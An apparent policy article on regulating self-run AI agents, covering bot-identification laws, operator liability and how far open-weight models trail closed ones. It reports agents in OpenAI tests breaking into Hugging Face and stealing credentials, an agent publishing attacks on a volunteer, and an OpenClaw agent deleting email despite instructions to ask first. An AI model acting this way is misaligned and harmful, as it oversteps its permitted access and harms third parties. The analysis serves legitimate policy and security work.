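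TollBit's *New federal bill could help websites take control of their content back* (2026) argues that complying with the bill would be easy because identifying a bot is simpler than hiding it. TollBit, which sells websites tools for managing AI traffic, has catalogued nearly 40 companies that sell disguised access to web pages, often by routing requests through home internet connections. They charge up to $22.50 per thousand pages. At the top price, staying hidden would cost $225,000 for a business copying 10 million pages, but only 45 cents for someone who wanted 20. The threat of fines may persuade large scrapers with offices in the United States to identify themselves, but it will do little about small or foreign ones.

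Neither bill would have covered the attack on Shambaugh, because the agent openly identified itself as an agent and its post did not burden a website.

### Suing the operator

Otsuka and colleagues report that no jurisdiction has a liability framework designed for autonomous agents, but general law still applies to the people who run them. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which a program can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the deal. If the home user's agent agrees to buy a bicycle, the user will usually have difficulty escaping the contract by arguing that they never reviewed it.

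Courts have also been unwilling to treat software as a separate wrongdoer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after the chatbot on its website gave wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its site and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

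A claim over the attack on Shambaugh would be harder. American law generally requires a private person suing for defamation to show that the defendant was at least careless about the truth. The operator told the agent to blog often and apparently did not check its posts, which a court might consider careless. But an accusation of prejudice may count as opinion, which the law protects, so Shambaugh would need to identify false statements of fact. A claim against GitHub would be unlikely to succeed, because federal law generally shields websites from liability for what their users post.

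Hadfield doubts that courts would hold operators responsible for agent behaviour they couldn't foresee. But an operator's claim that harm was unforeseeable becomes weaker each time an incident gets wide publicity. In early February 2026 an operator could plausibly say that nobody expected a coding agent to attack a volunteer, but that would be much harder to argue for someone who runs a similar agent today with the same instructions and no supervision.

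Ordinary liability rules fit self-run agents because they apply no matter who wrote the software or whether anyone approved it. Their weakness, as Hadfield argues, is the cost of tracing an operator to pursue a small claim. Platforms could reduce that cost by keeping account records for a fixed period and forwarding complaints to operators, which they could do without revealing names.

### Careless owners and determined offenders

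Most of these measures work much better on careless owners than on people who intend harm. A careless owner uses a real account, keeps the default settings and will usually respond to a warning. OpenClaw's developers could therefore influence many of these owners by changing the defaults so that the agent identifies itself in web requests, keeps a log, and asks for approval before it publishes anything about a named person. Anyone could remove these features, but someone who did would find it harder to plead carelessness. Under the federal bill, removing them might be evidence of intent to disguise the agent.

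The penalties should differ too. A fine of $53,000 would be far too harsh for a hobbyist whose agent visited a few pages under the wrong name, and fear of one could drive people away from self-run agents. For a first offence that caused no serious harm, a warning and a deadline to correct the setting would probably be enough.

Determined offenders will delete the settings, use other people's accounts and operate from abroad. Platforms can still make large-scale abuse unprofitable. If a fraudster earns an average of $3 from each account before the platform closes it, 10,000 free accounts bring in $30,000. If an identity check raises the cost of each account to $5, the fraudster loses $20,000 instead. The check doesn't need to detect agents, so it would work equally well against a fraudster who employed people.

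Somebody who wants to ruin one person's reputation needs only one account, and a $5 price would not deter them. A platform can remove the post once the victim complains, and a court can award damages if an investigator finds the agent's operator, but by then other people may have read and copied the post.

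## How much harm agents outside the rules can do

Some agents will stay outside any set of rules. How much that matters depends on what those agents let an offender do that the offender couldn't do otherwise. The best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. If they were years behind, a government could concentrate on companies and leave home users alone.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

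*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights were released. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the leading open-weight model, but the gap had grown to 93 days because another 29 days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

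The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models were four months behind the leading models on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. This test is generous, because an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it won in as few as 5% of simulated reruns of the scores. If it had to have the higher score outright, the gap would be six months. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't release all their best models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, estimates a gap of about 4.4 months by comparing how long a task each kind of model can handle.

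The gap in hacking ability is somewhat wider. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a longer test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model almost seven months older on that test. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a different set of tests.

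A model's average progress can hide its chance of completing an attack, which is what an attacker cares about. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the UK institute and its American counterpart, reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, an attacker who tried 22 times would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, badly protected systems.

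### What fits on a home computer

Few home users could run any of these models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz, and even GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The table's figures are based on half a byte per parameter and the 2025 launch prices of two Nvidia products: the RTX 5090, a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, and the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with 128 gigabytes. Shops have often charged more for the card.

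| Model | Memory for the weights | Hardware that could hold them | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 35-billion-parameter model | 17.5 GB | One RTX 5090, plus an ordinary PC | $1,999 for the card |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 160 GB | Two DGX Sparks | About $8,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | Twelve DGX Sparks | About $48,000 |

Twelve linked desktops would run Kimi K3 slowly, so the last figure is closer to a minimum than a recommendation.

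Somala and Emberson (2025), in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year*, found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from no more than a year earlier. That measurement dates from August 2025, but a rough check using Epoch AI's newer scores suggests the lag was still about a year in February 2026. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, scored 144.9 that month, with a margin of error from 141 to 151. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scored 147.3. A home user would run a compressed copy of the Qwen model, which usually performs a little worse.

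### One agent or thousands

The home user's computer can run one agent, or perhaps a few at once. Someone who wants to run a thousand will normally rent the computing power, which is fairly cheap. In AISI's long test, a run of 100 million tokens (fragments of words that the model reads or writes) cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. At those rates, a thousand runs would cost about $46,000 with GLM-5.2 or $1,190 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far in the test, so an attack using it would be less effective.

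An offender who rents computers to run a thousand agents depends on a provider that can shut them all down at once. Offenders therefore usually have to choose between a weaker agent that nobody can watch and a strong fleet that the provider can monitor. A ransomware gang can avoid this choice by spending $48,000 on its own machines or by using stolen cloud accounts.

### The Hugging Face breach

Agents run by a company, rather than by an individual, caused the most serious known incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests. According to Fortune (2026), some of the agents had been given impossible tasks and left one another messages about what they needed. They reasoned that the missing material might be on an outside website. They first broke into OpenAI's infrastructure, apparently didn't find the material there, and moved on to Hugging Face on 9 July.

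According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in by uploading a malicious dataset that made one of the company's servers run their code when it processed the file. They then collected passwords and access keys and spread through several groups of machines over a weekend. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that the activity lasted until 13 July and came to more than 17,600 actions. That averages roughly one action every 20 seconds, so a damaging attack doesn't require thousands of agents working at once. The agents reached five customer datasets that seemed related to the tests, internal credentials, a database and some code repositories (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, 2026). Hugging Face found no sign that altered software had reached its users.

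Hugging Face's own AI monitoring detected the intrusion. To reconstruct it, staff had to feed a log of the attacker's commands to a language model. They first tried leading hosted models, but the safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log within the company, which would have been a good reason to use a local model even if the hosted ones had accepted the requests.

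Hugging Face published its account on 16 July and reported the break-in to the police without knowing who was responsible. It guessed that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune reports that OpenAI apparently didn't know its agents had broken into another company until it read the disclosure.

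A certificate for OpenAI's products would probably not have prevented this incident. According to OpenAI's report, the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, so the danger came from testing agents without equivalent protection. An identity mark would have helped only if the agents had carried it while breaking in. The incident does support Hadfield's point that victims may be unable to find out whose agent attacked them, even when the operator is a well-known company.

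### Harm from self-run agents

So far the documented harm from OpenClaw has fallen mostly on the people who run it. In January 2026 the scanning company Censys found more than 21,000 installations that anyone on the internet could reach, and Li and colleagues put the number at about 500,000 in April. The two counts probably used different methods, so the increase may be exaggerated. An installation found by a scan may still require a password, and neither count shows how many attackers got in. Also in January, OpenClaw's developers fixed a flaw that could let an attacker take over an installation, even one that wasn't reachable from the internet, if its owner clicked one link.

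In early February the security company Koi examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and classed 341 as malicious, most of them designed to steal passwords. This is good evidence that criminals were targeting OpenClaw users, but Koi did not count victims. Agents can also do damage without an attacker. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, reported that month that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting email despite an instruction to ask first, and that Yue had to rush to the computer to stop it.

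Someone who hijacks an exposed agent can use its accounts to harm other people. Anyone checking a register would then find the agent's owner instead of the attacker, as they would after the theft of an Estonian code. There are few documented cases of a self-run agent harming a stranger on its own. The clearest is still the attack on Scott Shambaugh, though that agent ran on rented models.

The evidence on criminals' use of open-weight models is also limited. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cites a security consultant who said hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's limits. This account is second-hand and describes interest in the model rather than attacks. The best-documented criminal campaigns with AI agents used a hosted model. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that one criminal had used Claude to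 steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, and that a Chinese state-backed group had used it against about 30 targets.

Anthropic could describe those campaigns because they passed through its servers. If a gang ran the same campaign on its own computers, the victims would see a break-in but often couldn't tell which model, if any, was behind it. The record is therefore bound to understate what people do with self-run agents, by an unknown amount, so it isn't good evidence that criminals prefer hosted models.

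### What an open agent adds

Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do with hosted models, ordinary software or hired help. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that debates about open models should focus on marginal risk instead of total harm. For example, if a gang uses an agent it runs itself to write and send a million junk emails that it would otherwise have sent with an old mailing program, the agent's marginal risk is close to zero.

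Hosted models count in that comparison only as far as an offender can use them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and their tests were simulations. But AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models, and the joint study found the same of Kimi K3. A criminal may find a model that is six months behind but complies more useful than a newer one that refuses, in which case the capability gap is a poor measure of safety.

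Open-weight models add little to the risk of spam, because writing the text was never the hard part. If a home computer writes 40 words a second, it can produce a 200-word message every five seconds, or about 17,000 a day, far fewer than an ordinary bulk mailer sends. The messages would all be different, which makes them harder to filter, but the spammer still needs accounts or addresses that mail services haven't blocked, which the model doesn't supply.

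**Fraud.** A long confidence trick takes weeks of friendly messages, which limits how many victims one person can work on. An agent removes much of that limit. A hosted agent could do this too, because each message looks innocent by itself, but the company might eventually notice a pattern and close the account. A fraudster who runs the agent himself avoids that risk. The added harm is real but moderate, because he still needs a way to collect the money, and banks can intervene at that stage. Friendly conversation doesn't need this year's best model, so the capability lag of open-source agents offers almost no protection, and delaying new releases would do little against fraud.

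**Cyberattack.** Cyberattacks require scarce skill, which an open-weight model can supply. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to build attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A gang can reuse such an attack against many people until they update. A company hosting the model could have refused the work or banned the customer. Open-weight models probably add the most risk in the hands of moderately skilled criminals, since states already employ experts. Saxe adds in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, so an agent that helps privately with all their tasks could change their business more than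 tests of one skill suggest.

Defenders benefit from the same models, and from the delay before open models catch up. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which was then exceptionally good at hacking, to selected organisations. Fasano and colleagues say those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 made comparable abilities available to everyone about five months later. Five months is enough time to fix a browser, but often not enough to fix hospital equipment.

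### What the two sides conclude

People who favour open models point to the Hugging Face investigation. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai made a similar case when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have the tools that closed-model companies reserve for a few. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls Delangue's claim overstated because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

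The investigation shows that one well-staffed company needed an open-weight model once, which is weak evidence that open release helps defenders more than attackers overall. Companies that host models could solve part of the problem by giving verified investigators access without the usual filters, but investigators would still need to keep stolen credentials on their own machines. Papadatos has the stronger argument about organisations that are slow to update. Z.ai itself accepted that timing matters when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of checks with selected security partners, but many organisations take months to install a fix.

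The hacking tests show a serious added risk from a small number of very capable models, mostly too large for a home computer, in the hands of people who would not register. They don't show that every self-run agent needs a licence, as supporters of universal certification infer. A home user's agent, running a model about a year behind the best, adds little to what a fraudster or spammer can already do. Few self-run agents have been caught doing harm, but that doesn't show they are harmless, because nobody can see most of them. And if the lag on consumer hardware stays at about a year, a graphics card bought today will be able to run something close to today's best hacking model by the end of 2027.
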